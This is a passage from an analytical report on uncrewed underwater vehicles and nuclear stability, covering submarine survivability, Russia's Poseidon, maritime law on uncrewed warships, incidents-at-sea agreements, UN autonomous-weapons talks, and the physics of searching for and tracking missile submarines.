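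An intruder that wins this race can still be detected later, because the missile submarine can draw it within range of sensors run by the submarine's own side. Cold War analysts called this manoeuvre "delousing". Decoys also make the intruder's job harder, because each false contact takes time to investigate.

If Stefanick is right, both sides could spend heavily on UUVs and end up with safer second-strike forces, which would remove much of the "use it or lose it" pressure. But the analysis covers only China, Russia and the United States, and a newer nuclear power with one submarine and few sensors, the kind of state Moltz worried about, would benefit less. China and Russia also use ships, aircraft and attack submarines to guard their missile submarines. UUVs and mines could cheaply take over some of that work, freeing those forces to operate elsewhere, including in the waters around Taiwan.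 Protecting missile submarines this way might therefore make nuclear war less likely but conventional war more likely.

### When uncertainty makes an attacker cautious

An admiral who wants to send landing ships through a strait may not know whether it contains forty UUVs or none, or whether any that are there carry cameras or mines. Sweeping the strait takes time and reveals the plan, while skipping the sweep risks losing ships. Either way, the admiral has a reason to delay the attack. In Horowitz's account of Chinese thinking, this ambiguity "is itself a strategic asset".

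In the same testimony, Horowitz warns that a stronger Chinese undersea force would make it much harder to deter China over Taiwan. Uncertainty steadies relations only if it makes the side that would otherwise start the war more cautious. If the US Navy stays away because of Chinese UUVs, the uncertainty has restrained the defender but not the attacker.

Whether uncertainty encourages restraint also depends on the risks of waiting. The Chinese officials in Klare's account, who "assume the worst", face the same unknowns as the admiral but react in the opposite way. The admiral can stay outside the strait for another month and lose little, while a government that fears for its missile submarines may feel that it cannot wait.

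### Deterrence by detection

In a 2020 report for the Center for Strategic and Budgetary Assessments, a Washington think tank, Thomas Mahnken, Travis Sharp and Grace Kim argued that governments are less likely to attempt opportunistic aggression if they know that others are watching constantly and can publish what they see. They called this "deterrence by detection" and proposed using long-endurance drone aircraft to keep watch. A state that hopes to seize an island before anyone reacts needs surprise, or at least some doubt about what it is doing, and constant surveillance could deprive it of both.

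Chen and Li (2026) describe something similar at sea in *The implications of military unmanned maritime vehicles on the international maritime security order*. They suggest that uncrewed vessels could record a rival's normal patrols and port visits for long periods, so that an unusual deployment would stand out. In a crisis, the government operating the vessels could publish the evidence or show it to the rival. Chen works at the China Institute for Marine Affairs and Li at the Chinese military's National Defense University.

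Detection does not deter an attacker who is willing to go ahead in full view. The United States published detailed warnings about Russia's preparations before February 2022, and Russia invaded Ukraine anyway. Warnings from an uncrewed underwater vehicle that reports only when it surfaces may also arrive too late, and publishing a recording can reveal where the sensor was.

Chen and Li also want to go beyond mutual watchfulness to "one-sided transparency", achieved in peacetime as a foundation for any later conflict. A navy that can see its rival's movements while hiding its own is better placed both to deter an attack and to launch one.

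### Would a more equal sea be a calmer one?

Surveillance is part of a broader Chinese argument that uncrewed vessels will "re-balance" power at sea. Chen and Li mean that weaker states can close the gap in particular tasks, while major powers keep advantages such as global command networks. Their main evidence is that a Ukrainian explosive boat costs about $250,000 and an American Ford-class aircraft carrier about $13 billion, as much as 52,000 boats. A state that could never afford a carrier can still make a large navy more hesitant to approach its coast. Chen and Li concede that the gap could widen again, because a wide surveillance network needs satellites and computing power, which mostly belong to the major powers.

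A more equal balance is not necessarily a calmer one. According to Chen and Li, leaders who need not fear casualties may take "more assertive approaches" and use uncrewed vessels to probe a rival's political limits. Chen and Li list this among the benefits, but it is the moral hazard that worries Lin-Greenberg. Chen and Li are also less enthusiastic when the weaker state is a rival of China, describing the Philippines' interest in Ukrainian sea drones as a way "to create geopolitical friction".

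In *Naval Drones*, a paper for the Singapore research school RSIS, Chong and Pratama (2025) doubt that the vessels will shift power very far in any direction. They see naval drones as extending the reach of existing fleets and depending on satellites, intelligence and factories. They also expect any lead to be short-lived. Turkey's TB2 drone aircraft looked revolutionary in 2020, but suffered unsustainable losses over Ukraine once they faced strong air defences.

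This is a useful corrective to the parade footage, but it concerns naval power in general, and nuclear stability can depend on narrower changes. If better sensors let one navy follow a rival's only four missile submarines, the rival would lose its second strike at sea, even though little else about sea power would have changed.

### Hidden submarines and visible preparations

The stabilising arguments cannot all apply fully in the same stretch of water. Missile submarines are safe, and attackers are unsure of themselves, because vessels are hard to detect underwater, but deterrence by detection requires someone to detect them. As in the example of the captured UUV, a microphone placed to record attack submarines leaving port would also record the missile submarines.

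States can avoid some of this conflict by hiding some facts and revealing others. An invasion of Taiwan would involve large numbers of ships, crowded ports and stockpiles on land. Aircraft and satellites can watch all of these without finding submerged missile submarines. Soviet and American arms treaties relied on a similar division, in which each side could count the other's missile submarines and launch tubes while patrol areas stayed secret.

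Underwater preparations are much harder to fit into this scheme. If a state plans to open a war by laying mines from UUVs, the only warning may come from sensors in the channels that missile submarines use. Intentions are also harder to reveal than movements. A photograph of a UUV leaving port does not show its orders, and a state that hides payloads to keep attackers guessing also removes evidence that could reassure them.

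Publicity also makes restraint harder. Lin-Greenberg's version of 1960 ends well because both governments keep quiet, but deterrence by detection relies on the threat of exposure. Once a government has shown a captured UUV on television, both that government and the UUV's owner will find it harder to drop the matter. Showing the evidence privately to the rival would reduce this problem, though it would do less to rally allies.

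The arguments are therefore compatible if missile submarines stay hidden, large preparations for war are visible, and governments tell each other about incidents. UUVs alone will not create these conditions, because each navy gains by seeing more and hiding more than its rival.

### Poseidon

Russia's Poseidon is a difficult test of the idea that hidden uncrewed vehicles can make war less likely by making retaliation more certain. It is a nuclear-powered underwater vehicle with a nuclear warhead. A submarine releases it at sea, and it is meant to cross an ocean on its own and destroy a coastal target.

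Published figures for Poseidon differ. Dawn's *Russia tests nuclear-capable Poseidon super torpedo, Putin says* reports that Russian media give a length of 20 metres and a weight of 100 tonnes. It also cites arms control experts' estimate of a two-megaton warhead, more than a hundred times as powerful as the Hiroshima bomb. *Russia's doomsday submarine sets sail for the first time* (Nilsen, 2026) gives a length of 24 metres, a range of 10,000 km and a maximum depth of 1,000 metres. Horowitz cites a range nearly twice as long. Speed estimates range from about 110 km/h to 185 km/h, the figure Dawn (2025) attributes to analysts.

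On 29 October 2025, Vladimir Putin announced a successful test of Poseidon. He said that a submarine launched it with a booster engine and that the vehicle's reactor then ran "for a certain period of time". If true, this shows that the launch and the reactor worked, but not that Poseidon can cross an ocean or find a target. Six days later Putin declared it ready for deployment, although Cole (2026) notes in *What happened to Putin's six nuclear super weapons?* that there is little independent information about its status.

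In July 2026 the head of the Russian navy, Alexander Moiseyev, said that the fleet already had a submarine to carry Poseidon. *Россия достала козырь* (2026), a Russian translation of a Military Watch Magazine article, claimed in its headline that the Poseidon drone itself was on combat duty, which goes well beyond what Moiseyev said. The submarine in service is the Belgorod. The Khabarovsk, built specifically to carry Poseidon, reportedly has room for six of the drones and first went to sea in August 2026, six years after it was supposed to join the navy. Experts interviewed by the Russian newspaper Izvestia expect the first Poseidons to go on duty before 2030, according to the Chinese news site Phoenix (凤凰网, *核弹头+核动力！“波塞冬”鱼雷将成俄军水下反击王牌*, 2026).

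Putin presents Poseidon as an answer to American missile defences, which cannot stop a weapon that arrives underwater. An analyst writing for the Russian International Affairs Council, a Moscow think tank, describes it as a "deep second strike" that is virtually certain to reach almost any target. Its slowness also counts in its favour, because a weapon this slow is poorly suited to a surprise attack but adequate for retaliation. At 185 km/h, it would take more than two days to travel 10,000 km, whereas a long-range missile needs about half an hour. If Russian leaders trusted Poseidon, they might feel less pressure to fire their missiles on an unconfirmed warning.

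However, Russia probably does not need it. CSIS's *Russia's Nuclear-Powered Burevestnik Missile* argues that American defences would not eliminate Russia's second strike, with or without new Russian weapons. The article defends the American programme, but simple arithmetic supports this claim. The Congressional Research Service (2026) cites an estimate of 1,718 deployed Russian warheads. If a first strike destroyed half of them and a shield stopped nine-tenths of the rest, about 86 would get through.

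Poseidon would also be easier to detect at high speed, since a vehicle moving at over 100 km/h makes a great deal of noise. In *Signal and Substance*, the private intelligence firm Grey Dynamics judges Poseidon's reported characteristics inconsistent with Russian claims of a fast weapon that evades defences. At a quieter 9 km/h, the same journey would take over six weeks.

Poseidon's long journey creates a danger that a missile's short flight does not. If Russia launched a Poseidon and agreed to a ceasefire the next day, it would have to send a recall order to a vehicle that might be hundreds of metres down, beyond the reach of ordinary naval radio. If the order failed to arrive, the vehicle could destroy a city after the ceasefire. Engineers could make it rise regularly to receive orders, but that would make it easier to find.

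The case for Poseidon as a purely retaliatory weapon weakens further if Russia stations it far from home. The military expert Dmitry Boltenkov told Izvestia that it could wait motionless in the ocean until it received a signal. From 100 km away, it could reach a coast in under an hour. A Poseidon waiting near one of the two American missile submarine bases could threaten every submarine in port there. The Russian International Affairs Council's analyst mentions sending several on patrol to demonstrate an opponent's vulnerability, but thinks retaliation fits Russian tradition better. News.de's *Wirbel um Putins Superwaffe* reports that pro-Kremlin commentators have already threatened Britain with the weapon over arms for Ukraine, but that experts consider its use extremely unlikely.

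Poseidon, a large underwater vehicle with a nuclear warhead, could also make ordinary UUVs more alarming, because a coastguard that detects an unidentified craft of similar size has to consider that it may be carrying one too. Existing arms limits offer little help. New START, the last treaty restricting Russian and American strategic forces, expired in February 2026. Russian officials said they would respect its central limits as long as the United States did, but those limits covered missiles and bombers, not underwater vehicles.

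The effect on stability therefore depends largely on where Russia keeps the weapons. Six Poseidons aboard a submarine in Russian home waters would add to a second-strike capability that Russia already has, while six on the seabed off the American coast would look like preparation for a first strike. Analysts can count the carrier submarines in satellite pictures of their ports, but the pictures don't show whether a submarine that left with six Poseidons returned with all of them.

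## The case that the outcome depends on agreed rules

Some writers argue that an uncrewed vehicle's effect on stability depends heavily on whether rivals share expectations about where it may go, how its owner marks it and what a state that finds it may do. Where Russia keeps its Poseidons is one matter on which rivals could share such expectations.

The captured UUV in the South China Sea shows how such expectations could matter. Suppose Washington and Beijing had agreed to keep uncrewed vehicles 100 km from each other's missile submarine bases and to report any they recovered within a day. American planners would have had a reason to keep the vehicle out of the channel. If it had drifted in anyway, Chinese officials would have had a number to call before sending their submarines to sea.

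Steps like these are confidence-building measures, voluntary or agreed actions that reduce misunderstanding between rivals. *Confidence-Building Measures for Artificial Intelligence* (Shoker, Reddie and colleagues, 2023) lists crisis hotlines, foreign observers at military exercises and rules for encounters between rival navies as historical examples. Such measures are easier to negotiate than treaties, and governments can start with small ones. But most of them leave every vehicle in service, so they help only if much of the danger comes from misunderstanding. A rival would still fear UUVs that could reliably follow its missile submarines, even if it understood them perfectly.

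### Is an uncrewed vessel a warship?

The 1982 UN Convention on the Law of the Sea already settles some of these questions. The United States never ratified it but treats many of its provisions as customary law, as Global ECCO's *Uncrewed and Autonomous Systems* notes. The convention's drafters had crewed ships in mind, so the definition of a warship in Article 29 is hard to apply to uncrewed vessels.

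CIMSEC's *Unmanned Maritime Systems and Warships* reproduces the definition of a warship. The ship must belong to a state's armed forces, carry external marks of its nationality, be commanded by a commissioned officer, and be "manned by a crew which is under regular armed forces discipline". A navy can easily mark an unmanned underwater vehicle with its nationality, but the requirements for a commander and crew are harder to meet.

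Lawyers who would count UUVs as warships appeal to the article's purpose. According to Marine Technology News, the wording goes back to a 1907 treaty on converting merchant ships into warships. Governments wanted naval crews to answer to the state, unlike the crews of privateers, private ships that some states had licensed to fight. Everybody assumed that warships would have people aboard, so the wording was not meant to ensure it. On this reading, operators in a naval control room meet the crew requirement just as a crew at sea does.

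The argument works better for remote control than for autonomy. The Strategist's *How should the law treat underwater maritime autonomous vehicles?* says that a remotely controlled vehicle arguably meets the definition of a warship, but that the command and crew requirements are both a problem for a fully autonomous one. Oddly, this means Excalibur might have been a warship while operators in Australia were steering it but not if the link had failed.

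Putting people aboard doesn't necessarily settle a vessel's legal status. Two American uncrewed surface vessels, Ranger and Mariner, have reportedly carried a civilian master on the bridge rather than a commissioned officer, and Lawfare treats the effect on their status as an open question.

A UUV that isn't a warship could be a weapon. *The Legal Characterization of Lethal Autonomous Maritime Systems* (Nasu and Letts, 2020) lists torpedo and naval mine as the alternatives in its subtitle. Hague Convention VIII, another treaty of 1907, bans torpedoes that stay dangerous after missing their target, and drifting contact mines unless they become harmless within an hour of leaving their owner's control. No such rule applies to warships, so an armed UUV that loses contact for a week might have to disarm itself if it counts as a weapon, but not if it counts as a warship.

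RSIS's *The Unresolved Legal Status of Maritime Drones* recommends that states classify vehicles case by case, because the vehicles differ so much in size and use. This is sensible for the owner but less helpful to a rival, since a foreign coastguard cannot see a vehicle's payload and so cannot use it to classify the vehicle.

Warship status matters in peacetime because a coastal state may not board a foreign warship or use force to make it obey local law. In war, only warships have the right to attack. Sovereign immunity, which shields a state's property from other states' police and courts, extends beyond warships. Baker concludes that government vehicles on non-commercial service have this immunity, crewed or not, though for craft that aren't ships the protection comes from custom, and lawyers contest it. China and the United States disagreed over this in 2016, and China returned the American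 vehicle after about five days without the two governments settling what it was.

To claim immunity, a government also has to admit that it owns the vehicle. If it leaves a UUV unmarked so that it can deny responsibility, it cannot use its best legal argument for getting the vehicle back until it acknowledges ownership.

### What a coastal state may do

A state's territorial sea extends up to 12 nautical miles, about 22 km, from its coast. Foreign ships may cross it if their passage is "innocent", which excludes spying on the coastal state's defences and launching military devices. Article 20 of the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea requires submarines and other underwater vehicles to travel on the surface there and show their flag. An uncrewed underwater vehicle on innocent passage therefore may not stay submerged, and one that records naval movements isn't on innocent passage even if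 it surfaces.

A coastal state's permitted response depends on the vehicle's status. The state may ask a warship to comply with its rules and, if the warship ignores the request, require it to leave. Against other ships on non-innocent passage, it may take "necessary steps", according to The Strategist. A craft that isn't a ship probably has no right of passage at all, according to Baker. If a submerged UUV doesn't respond to a request to leave, the coastal state cannot easily tell whether it has ignored the request or is out of contact, and the convention does not specify how much force the state may then use.

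Beyond the territorial sea, the exclusive economic zone extends to 200 nautical miles, about 370 km. The coastal state controls fishing, drilling and scientific research there, while other states keep the freedom to navigate, including underwater. The United States maintains that this freedom covers military surveillance, but China objects to such surveillance in its own zone.

UUVs make this old dispute harder to resolve. Writing about vehicles found in Indonesian waters, Liliansa (2025) points out in *Unmanned Underwater Vehicle* that the same data can serve both science and the military. A temperature profile helps a climate researcher and also shows where a submarine could hide from sonar. The vehicle's owner would need the coastal state's consent to collect the profile for research, but the United States would say that no consent was necessary if the purpose was military, even though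 the measurements could be identical.

On the high seas, only the flag state has authority over a ship, apart from narrow exceptions such as piracy and ships without a nationality. A rival may follow a government UUV there but may not seize it. In peacetime, a rival may also legally trail the missile submarines of a second-strike force, which is the act that worries nuclear strategists most.

The law on underwater nuclear weapons has a similar gap. The Seabed Treaty of 1971 bans states from placing them on the ocean floor beyond a 12-mile coastal zone, but it may not cover a Poseidon waiting on the seabed off the American coast. During the negotiations, the United States took the position that vehicles able to navigate in the water should count as ships, even while resting on the bottom. Russia could now use that argument for Poseidon.

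### Two agreements between navies

The best-known model for new rules is the Incidents at Sea Agreement, which the United States and the Soviet Union signed in May 1972. Their ships and aircraft had been harassing each other for years, and an American destroyer had collided with two Soviet ships in two days in 1967. The agreement set out how crews should behave while spying on each other, but it didn't stop the spying or limit the size of either navy.

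The Code for Unplanned Encounters at Sea addresses similar problems. Twenty-one navies, including those of the United States and China, adopted it in the Chinese port of Qingdao in 2014. The code is voluntary, and much of it consists of radio procedures and standard signals that help crews who don't share a language explain what they are doing.

| Requirement | Agreement | Could a submerged UUV comply? |
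|---|---|---|
| Keep a safe distance | Both | Yes, if it detects the other vessel and its software contains the rule |
| Signal intentions by flag, light, sound or radio | Both | Only on the surface, unless navies agree on an underwater signal |
| Do not simulate attacks, for example by aiming weapons at a ship | Both | Yes, but the other side may be unable to tell |
| Announce dangerous activities, normally three to five days ahead | 1972 | Yes, because officials ashore make the announcement |
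| Exchange information about incidents through naval attachés | 1972 | Yes, though the owner may learn of an incident late |
| Hold regular meetings to review how the rules are working | 1972 | Yes |

The duties of officials on land carry over to UUVs fairly well, but those of two captains in sight of each other mostly do not. The 1972 agreement also defines a warship as having a crew and covers only "manned" aircraft, so the two governments would have to amend it or write a new one to cover UUVs.

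An underwater signal could replace some of the radio calls. In 2017 NATO adopted JANUS, a standard that lets different underwater devices identify themselves and make contact using sound at about 11,500 hertz. These signals can travel several kilometres, far enough for a patrol boat's crew to use them to find out who owns a nearby UUV. An owner who has spent heavily on stealth will not want the vehicle to answer strangers, but might accept one that replies only inside agreed areas, or only after someone has clearly found it.

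The 1972 agreement also did little for submarines. It requires surface ships exercising with submerged submarines to display warning signals, but it has no rules for two submarines that meet underwater. In March 1993, with the agreement still in force, the American attack submarine Grayling collided with a Russian missile submarine it had been following in the Barents Sea.

### Proposals for uncrewed vehicles

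In *AI and International Stability* (2021), Horowitz and Paul Scharre, a former US Army Ranger who studies autonomous weapons, proposed an incidents agreement for autonomous systems, modelled on the 1972 agreement. A crew that comes too close to a rival's ship can apologise, change course or call headquarters. When an autonomous vehicle does the same, observers may not know whether the manoeuvre was an order, a design choice or a fault. Agreed rules would make the vehicle's behaviour easier to predict. Horowitz and Scharre also suggested marking autonomous systems, declaring some areas off limits to them and banning uncrewed platforms that launch nuclear weapons.

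For UUVs, such an agreement would have to consist largely of instructions that software can follow alone. One instruction might require a vehicle to turn back after three sonar pulses in an agreed pattern. A coastguard could then try the signal before using a net or a depth charge. But it could also easily use the signal to drive off every foreign UUV it detected, including those in waters where they had a right to be. Navies would therefore probably accept the signal only near bases and other sensitive places.

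#### Closed areas

A closed area would bar a rival's attack submarines and UUVs from waters where a state keeps its missile submarines. Arms control specialists proposed such sanctuaries during the Cold War. The idea suits UUVs in one respect, because a vehicle that is out of contact can still stay outside a fixed boundary if its owner allows a few kilometres for navigation errors.

Size is a difficulty. If the area is too small, an attacker could bombard all of it without finding the submarines. Suppose each nuclear warhead destroyed any submarine within 6 km. Ignoring gaps and overlaps, an attacker would need

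(R / 6)² warheads

to cover a circle with a radius of R km. A radius of 100 km gives about 280 warheads, which a large nuclear power could spare. A radius of 300 km gives 2,500, more than the 1,718 that Russia is estimated to have deployed. But a circle that big in the South China Sea would cover busy shipping lanes and waters that several countries claim. The United States would be agreeing to keep its submarines out of seas where it regularly sends warships to assert that anyone may sail.

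Closing an area to foreign UUVs could also make each one found there more likely to be a threat. Suppose 100 foreign UUVs a year enter the waters around a base, 90 for ordinary spying and 10 to practise hunting missile submarines. The two governments then close the area, and the owner withdraws 80 of the first group but only 2 of the second. The number of intruders falls to 18, so there are far fewer chances for an incident. However, 8 of those 18 are practising to hunt submarines, so the probability that any one intruder is doing so has risen from 10% to 44%. The coastal state would be right to take each discovery more seriously. Closed areas therefore need a reliable way for the owner to explain a stray vehicle, or the few incidents that still occur could be worse.

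#### Notice, markings and returns

A rule requiring advance notice is less demanding for the owner. In 1988 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to notify each other at least 24 hours before test launches of long-range ballistic missiles, including those fired from submarines. Each notice gave a launch area, which didn't reveal the submarine's exact position. A navy could announce a trial of an uncrewed underwater vehicle in the same way, naming a large area and a month. It would be unlikely to announce a spying mission, so the absence of notice about a vehicle would still be hard to interpret.

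Markings can help even if nobody reads them until a vehicle is out of the water. The law of the sea already requires research equipment to show its state of registry and carry warning signals. A military UUV could carry a sealed plate inside its hull to identify its owner. The plate would not help a rival find the vehicle, but it would reduce the danger Baker raised of a victim blaming the wrong country. The owner would lose only its deniability, which some owners want to keep.

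An agreement on recovered vehicles could start by requiring the finder to report a vehicle promptly and return it within a set time. A stricter version would protect the owner's secrets by forbidding the finder to open it. But a government that fears for its missile submarines wants to know whether the vehicle carries a mine or a camera, and looking inside is the quickest way to find out. A better agreement might let the finder examine the payload with the owner's representative present, but not the software or stored data. Any recordings of missile submarines would still be in the stored data, which the finder could not check.

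### The UN talks on autonomous weapons

The main international talks on autonomous weapons take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a UN treaty with 128 member states. It restricts particular weapons through separate protocols, such as one banning blinding lasers. After more than ten years of discussion, most governments wanted the treaty's November 2026 review conference in Geneva to start negotiations on a protocol for autonomous weapons.

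On 29 October a UN General Assembly committee voted 163 to 5, with 9 abstentions, to call for negotiations. The United States, Russia, Israel, Belarus and North Korea voted against and China abstained, according to the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞 in *自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず* (2026). But the review conference works by consensus, so a single state can block a decision.

Russia blocked the agenda on the first day. In *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, Løvold (2026) describes how the wording changed on the final night. At about 2 a.m. on 21 November, the draft still called for experts to "negotiate" an instrument that included "prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both phrases. By 3:30 a.m., "negotiate" had been replaced with "elaborate", and "prohibitions and restrictions" had been removed.

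The experts will meet for ten days a year in 2027 and 2028 and then recommend whether the text should be binding. The United States had argued for a voluntary text, with a first version by the end of 2029. JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) reports that the conference's Swiss president, Julien Thöni, called the result a "significant step forward", while the Red Cross regretted the lack of a clear mandate to negotiate a treaty. Thöni has a point, since the experts previously had only to assemble elements for a possible instrument and now must write one, though any state can still veto it.

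The conference endorsed the elements, which the experts had adopted by consensus on 4 September. They describe a lethal autonomous weapon system as one that can identify, select and attack a target without an operator stepping in. 日本時事新聞 reports that states should keep such weapons under a responsible human command, limit how long and where they operate, and ensure they can be deactivated where feasible. The United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties to the Convention* transcribes Austria's complaint at a preparatory meeting that a few delegations had brought about major changes and deletions at the last minute.

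The December 2025 draft of the elements, GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), has no maritime provisions, though its description is broad enough to include a UUV that selects and torpedoes a ship. Limits on duration and area, and a means of deactivation, would be useful for a vehicle that its owner cannot contact. But the draft concerns the use of weapons in armed conflict, so it would not govern an unarmed UUV listening outside a naval base in peacetime. It also does not address the safety of missile submarines. A United Nations transcript also records Turkey's understanding that the elements create no new legal obligations.

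The convention has left out naval weapons before. Its protocol on mines expressly excludes anti-ship mines at sea. Rules for peacetime encounters between uncrewed vessels would more naturally come from navies, as earlier rules for encounters at sea did in 1972 and 2014.

### Would the states that matter obey?

Critics of this approach point out that rules restrain only those who expect to be seen. A Soviet captain who aimed guns at an American destroyer in 1973 knew that the Americans were watching and would complain at the next meeting, whereas a government that sends an unmarked UUV into a closed area expects nobody to find it. It is also unclear whether anyone could check compliance with limits on UUVs.

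Vague law can help a government that wants to provoke a rival. Baker warns that such a government could use an uncrewed vehicle as bait, hoping that the target will retaliate illegally and look like the aggressor. Clearer rules on what the finder of a vehicle may do would make this harder, because the target would know which responses were lawful.

Rules for the finder also avoid much of the problem of hidden violations, because they apply only after somebody has found a vehicle, and the finder has to comply openly. They can also reward honesty. If states agreed to return marked vehicles promptly and let finders keep unmarked ones, an owner would have to weigh deniability against losing an expensive craft and everything stored on it. This would not stop a determined spy, but it might persuade a navy to mark the vehicles it uses for routine patrols, which would make unmarked ones stand out.

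A harder objection is that some governments value the present uncertainty, as Australia does with the Ghost Shark. Shoker and colleagues note that states often resist agreements that reveal too much about their capabilities, and are even less likely to limit those capabilities without a guarantee that rivals will do the same. In the votes on autonomous weapons, two of the leading military powers opposed negotiations and a third abstained, which fits this pattern.

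Supporters of rules can reply that the United States, Russia and China all have missile submarines to protect as well as rivals' submarines to find, so each might give up some freedom to hunt if its own submarines became safer in return. But a navy that is confident in its own submarines and good at finding other people's would give up more than it gained, and the United States has been in that position for most of the nuclear age.

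The 1972 agreement suggests which rules are most likely to succeed. Both navies had suffered collisions, neither had to reveal a secret, and each could see whether the other was keeping its word. Prompt reporting and the return of recovered vehicles come closest to meeting those conditions, and closed areas are furthest from meeting them. American and Soviet negotiators regulated surface ships but left their submarines free to follow each other underwater, and Washington and Moscow did not extend the agreement to submarines even after the 1993 collision.

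## Can uncrewed vehicles find and follow missile submarines?

To threaten a state's second strike, a UUV would have to find a missile submarine and stay close to it, as the American attack submarine did before it hit a Russian one in 1993. The UUV would need to search a patrol area, detect a faint sound, recognise it as a missile submarine's, and follow the submarine for weeks. Other vehicles would have to do the same with the rest of the fleet.

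Navies keep their real detection ranges secret, so the published debate relies on physics, search theory and estimates.

### Searching

The simplest model treats the search as random. Suppose n vehicles move at speed v for a time t through an area A, and each detects any submarine within a strip of width W. The chance that they detect a particular submarine at least once is

P = 1 − exp(−nWvt/A)

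The vehicles sweep a total area of nWvt. Sweeping an area equal to A gives only a 63% chance of finding the submarine, because the strips overlap and the submarine can move into water they have already searched. Reaching 95% takes three times as much sweeping, and no amount reaches 100%.

Suppose each vehicle can hear a submarine up to 5 km away on either side, so W is 10 km, and travels at 5 km/h. It covers 1,200 km² a day. A hundred such vehicles would need about 25 days for a 95% chance of detecting one submarine in 1 million km², roughly the area of Egypt. To have the same chance within 10 days over 30 million km², roughly the area of Africa, would take about 7,500 vehicles, plus more to cover for those in transit or under repair.

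The 5 km range may be too optimistic. Stefanick cites a Chinese naval study of the Miyako Strait, near Okinawa, which estimated that an American ship towing a long line of microphones would detect a slow Chinese submarine at 1 to 6 km. If the vehicles could detect submarines only within 1 km on either side, searching the 30 million km² would take about 37,500 of them.

A navy can do better than random search if it keeps track of where it has looked. Finabel (2026), a research centre run by European armies, describes a method in which analysts simulate many possible paths for the submarine, give each a probability, and update the probabilities as signals arrive. Suppose the submarine is equally likely to be in either of two areas, and a search of the first area would have an 80% chance of finding it if it were there. If that search finds nothing, the chance that the submarine is there falls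 from 50% to 17%, so the vehicles should move to the other area. The advantage over random search shrinks as the submarine moves.

In Stefanick's example, ten crewed attack submarines hunt five missile submarines in a bastion of 3 million km². The assumptions favour the hunters: each boat searches at 10 km/h and detects everything within 10 km, nobody interferes, and the hunters know which fifth of the bastion each target is in. They still need about 180 days for a 95% chance of detecting any particular submarine. Their chance of having detected all five is about 10% after 60 days and 77% after 180 days.

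Each of Stefanick's attack submarines sweeps as much water per hour as four of the UUVs in the example above, so 40 UUVs could search as fast as his ten submarines. A rich navy could afford that many. So a bastion isn't too large for UUVs to search, although an ocean might be.

### Detecting and identifying

A vehicle's software must repeatedly determine whether the noise its sensors pick up includes a submarine. If engineers make the software more sensitive, it misses fewer submarines but produces more false alarms.

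Suppose each vehicle in the illustration raises one false alarm a day. The hundred vehicles searching 1 million km² would raise 100 false alarms a day and encounter the submarine about once every eight days, so only about one report in 830 would be real. In the search of 30 million km², about one report in 25,000 would be a real contact with any given submarine.

How much false alarms delay a search depends on who investigates them. Stefanick notes that the delay depends roughly on the number of false alarms per hour multiplied by the hours needed to investigate each one. If a vehicle can settle each alarm by itself in two hours, the search takes about 8% longer, but if each alarm takes a day, the search takes twice as long. If the vehicle has to call for an aircraft or an attack submarine, the larger search would produce 7,500 calls a day, which no navy could answer.

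Small vehicles also have more difficulty detecting submarines by sound. Long lines of microphones are better at separating a faint signal from background noise, but a small UUV has little room for them on its hull and must manoeuvre carefully if it tows them. Its own machinery adds noise, and quieter machinery usually requires a larger hull, which creates more drag and uses up the stored energy faster.

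Ocean conditions can affect detection more than decades of work on quieter submarines. Background noise in the deep South China Sea varies by a factor of 100 between winter and summer. East of Hainan, where China bases missile submarines, a small change in direction can alter sound loss by 20 to 30 decibels, a 100- to 1,000-fold difference in power. NATO scientists found that warmer surface water caused by climate change could sharply reduce sonar range in parts of the North Atlantic and western Pacific, according to EHN's *Warming oceans could help submarines hide better from sonar detection*.

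A vehicle that detects a submarine must then identify it. A Chinese or Russian bastion may contain attack submarines as well as missile submarines, and shallow water filters out the high frequencies that help distinguish them at a distance. The defender can exploit this difficulty by playing a recording of one of its own submarines through an underwater loudspeaker. Russia has advertised a large UUV, Surrogat-V, as able to imitate a submarine and travel over 1,400 km, though Stefanick says outsiders cannot confirm whether it works.

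### Following one submarine

Passive sonar gives the direction of a sound but usually not its distance. A loud submarine far away and a quiet one nearby can produce the same signal. A listener can try to estimate the distance by moving sideways, because the direction of a nearby source changes more than that of a distant one. But the submarine is moving too. In the 12 minutes a UUV takes to travel 1 km at 5 km/h, a submarine at 9 km/h covers 1.8 km. This makes it hard to work out how much of the change in direction came from the UUV's own movement.

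A single vessel tracking a submarine by sound has to manoeuvre much more sharply than its target. It also needs greater speed and endurance to keep this up for weeks. American attack submarines were fast and quiet enough to follow Soviet submarines this way during the Cold War, but UUVs lack the endurance. A study from China's Dalian Naval Academy calculated that a large American UUV with an improved hydrogen power source could travel 2,780 km at 9.3 km/h, but only 560 km at 19 km/h. It could therefore keep up with a slow submarine for about 12 days and a faster one for about 30 hours, while missile submarines patrol for months.

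Diesel engines would extend the range but make more noise. A small nuclear reactor would solve the endurance problem, but Stefanick expects that making the vehicle quiet enough would bring its cost close to that of an attack submarine.

Several UUVs can locate a submarine without such sharp manoeuvres. If two of them hear it from different places, their bearings cross at its position. But they have to share their data, and the submarine may hear the transmissions. They also have to hand over to fresh vehicles as their energy runs out. Stefanick estimates that such a relay across 10 million km² of ocean would require about 100,000 UUVs, because a replacement must always be waiting within 10 km, the assumed range of an underwater message.

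That number depends heavily on the assumed range. At 50 km the relay would need only 4,000 vehicles, though the messages would have to be much louder. A vehicle could also surface and call for help by radio, but it might lose the submarine while doing so. A replacement 100 km away, travelling at the Ghost Shark's published speed of 13 km/h, would take nearly eight hours to arrive, and the submarine could be another 70 km away by then.

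Active sonar measures a target's distance by how long an echo takes to return, but its pulses reveal the searcher. CSIS's *Unmanned Underwater Vehicle (UUV) Systems for Submarine Detection* argues that UUVs make this risk more acceptable because they can send out pulses without endangering sailors. Hudson Institute's *Fighting into the Bastions* makes a similar case for uncrewed surface vessels, which could tow powerful low-frequency sonars and trail submarines at long range.

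Following a submarine openly with active sonar is more plausible than trailing it silently, at least in the open sea and in peacetime. Surface vessels can carry more fuel than uncrewed underwater vehicles (UUVs) and use ordinary radio. But the submarine would know it was being followed and could head for waters where its own navy could jam, block or, in wartime, sink the pursuer. CSIS gives a possible range of tens to thousands of kilometres for active sonar, but the long ranges require large, low-frequency equipment. Stefanick cites ranges of 3.5 to 5 km for a 10,000-hertz sonar in the Yellow Sea, and a small UUV would be more likely to carry that kind of sonar.

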